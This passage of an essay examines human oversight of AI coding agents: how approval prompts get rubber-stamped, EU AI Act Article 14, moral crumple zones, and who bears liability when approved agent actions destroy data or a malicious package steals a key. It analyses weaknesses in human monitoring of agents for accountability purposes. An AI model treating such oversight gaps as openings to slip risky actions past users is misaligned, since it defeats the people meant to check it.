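Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category includes AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. It would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that fixes a login page. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People who use AI only for personal purposes don't have this duty.

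Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but another part of the Digital Omnibus postponed it. The postponement took effect in July, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to AI used for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Anthropic's 97% approval rate raises the question of whether a prompt people almost always approve could satisfy Article 14. Any answer is an interpretation, because the article doesn't apply yet and Claude Code is not normally a high-risk system. A provider could argue that the article requires it only to make oversight possible, and that a visible prompt with a working "no" button does that. If the agent is nearly always right, people should approve nearly everything.

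A regulator could reply that people must be able to oversee the system *effectively*, and that the stated purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, so the catch rate matters much more than the approval rate. If a provider's own tests showed that people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, the provider would struggle to defend the prompt as the main safeguard. The prompt might still be acceptable alongside a sandbox and an automated reviewer, since Article 14 calls for measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

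*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticises governance rules for listing what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether they realistically can. One of its suggestions is to plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many the overseer catches. About 100 planted requests would be enough to estimate a catch rate to within ten percentage points. But the planted requests would also make dangerous requests less rare, which could make people more alert than usual. The paper also warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

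### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

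One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light indicated that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. An approval prompt can mislead in a similar way when it shows a command but not its effect.

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the drop in attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works.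 Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez bore some blame, since a driver who had watched the road might have been able to brake. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car drive itself for hours, and people's attention predictably fails in such jobs. Elish's idea is most useful in cases like this if it leads investigators to ask how much control the person had, and less useful as a general excuse for anyone who supervises a machine.

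An agent's user always has formal control because they can press "no", but their practical control depends on whether they could have noticed the danger, understood it and kept checking at the pace the agent set. The user becomes a "moral crumple zone" if they are blamed for more than they could practically have prevented.

### Holding the user responsible

The user chose to use an agent, decided what it could access, and benefits from the time it saves. They often know things nobody else does, such as which folder holds the only copy of a client's records. They could have refused the request or asked for an explanation. Many users have also turned the prompts off, which makes it harder for them to complain that the prompts didn't protect them.

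Someone who clicks "allow" without reading a prompt to delete records hasn't decided to delete them, so it would be unfair to treat them as if they had. Their fault is carelessness. How serious it is depends on how much care was reasonable, given the number of prompts they had to answer.

### Holding the designer responsible

The designer decides how many prompts appear, what they show and which button is easiest to press. A company with many users can also measure how people respond, so it may know a safeguard is failing, while each user sees only their own session. Once it knows this, it can't reasonably call unread approvals unforeseeable.

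On product safety, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* says that a warning generally doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have designed the danger out. An approval prompt is often a kind of warning, and a sandbox or a recoverable archive is often the safer design. But US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

The main argument against holding designers fully liable is that they can't know what each user wants. Full liability could also drive out small developers, give users less reason to be careful, and lead designers to block useful actions.

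### Dividing responsibility by the cost of prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose an agent has 100,000 users, and each year one in 1,000 of them loses a folder worth $2,000 after approving its deletion. Users could prevent half of these losses if each spent ten more minutes a year checking deletion prompts. At $36 an hour, the rate Lin used, their time would be worth $600,000. The designer could instead spend $50,000 a year on an archive that recovers 90% of the folders.

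| Who takes precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Users | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Designer | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Both | $650,000 | $10,000 | $660,000 |

With these invented figures, the designer should build the archive, and users would be right not to spend the extra time. This changes when only the user has the necessary information. If a company has two customers named Chen, the user can tell in a second whether an email is going to the right one, but the designer would have to guess.

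The same test suggests different answers for different unread approvals:

| What happened | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The only prompt of the day named the live database it would delete | The user, by reading one line |
| The dangerous request came after 60 harmless ones in the same box | The designer, by asking less often and making the dangerous request look different |
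| `cargo build` ran a malicious package that stole a private key | The designer, by running the command in a sandbox |
| A manager set targets that left no time to read prompts | The employer, by changing the targets |
| A user gave the agent live passwords for a task that didn't need them | The user, or the employer that issued the passwords |

The attacker who wrote the malicious package is the most to blame for the theft, but victims can rarely find attackers or make them pay. The others may share responsibility. In the second row, for example, a user who had noticed they were no longer reading could have taken a break.

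The EU's revised Product Liability Directive divides some losses in a similar way. It covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets people claim compensation for certain harms from defective products, including the destruction of personal files. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but not merely because a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the damage. The directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help the company that lost its client's records.

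How the law treats an unread click will also affect how many prompts designers show. If any click moved the blame to the user, designers could reduce their liability by asking about everything, even though the extra prompts would make users less likely to catch a dangerous request. Those prompts would not protect designers if a click counted only when the user had a realistic chance to judge the request. Courts would then need to know what the prompt showed and how many had come before it, so designers would have a reason to record both.
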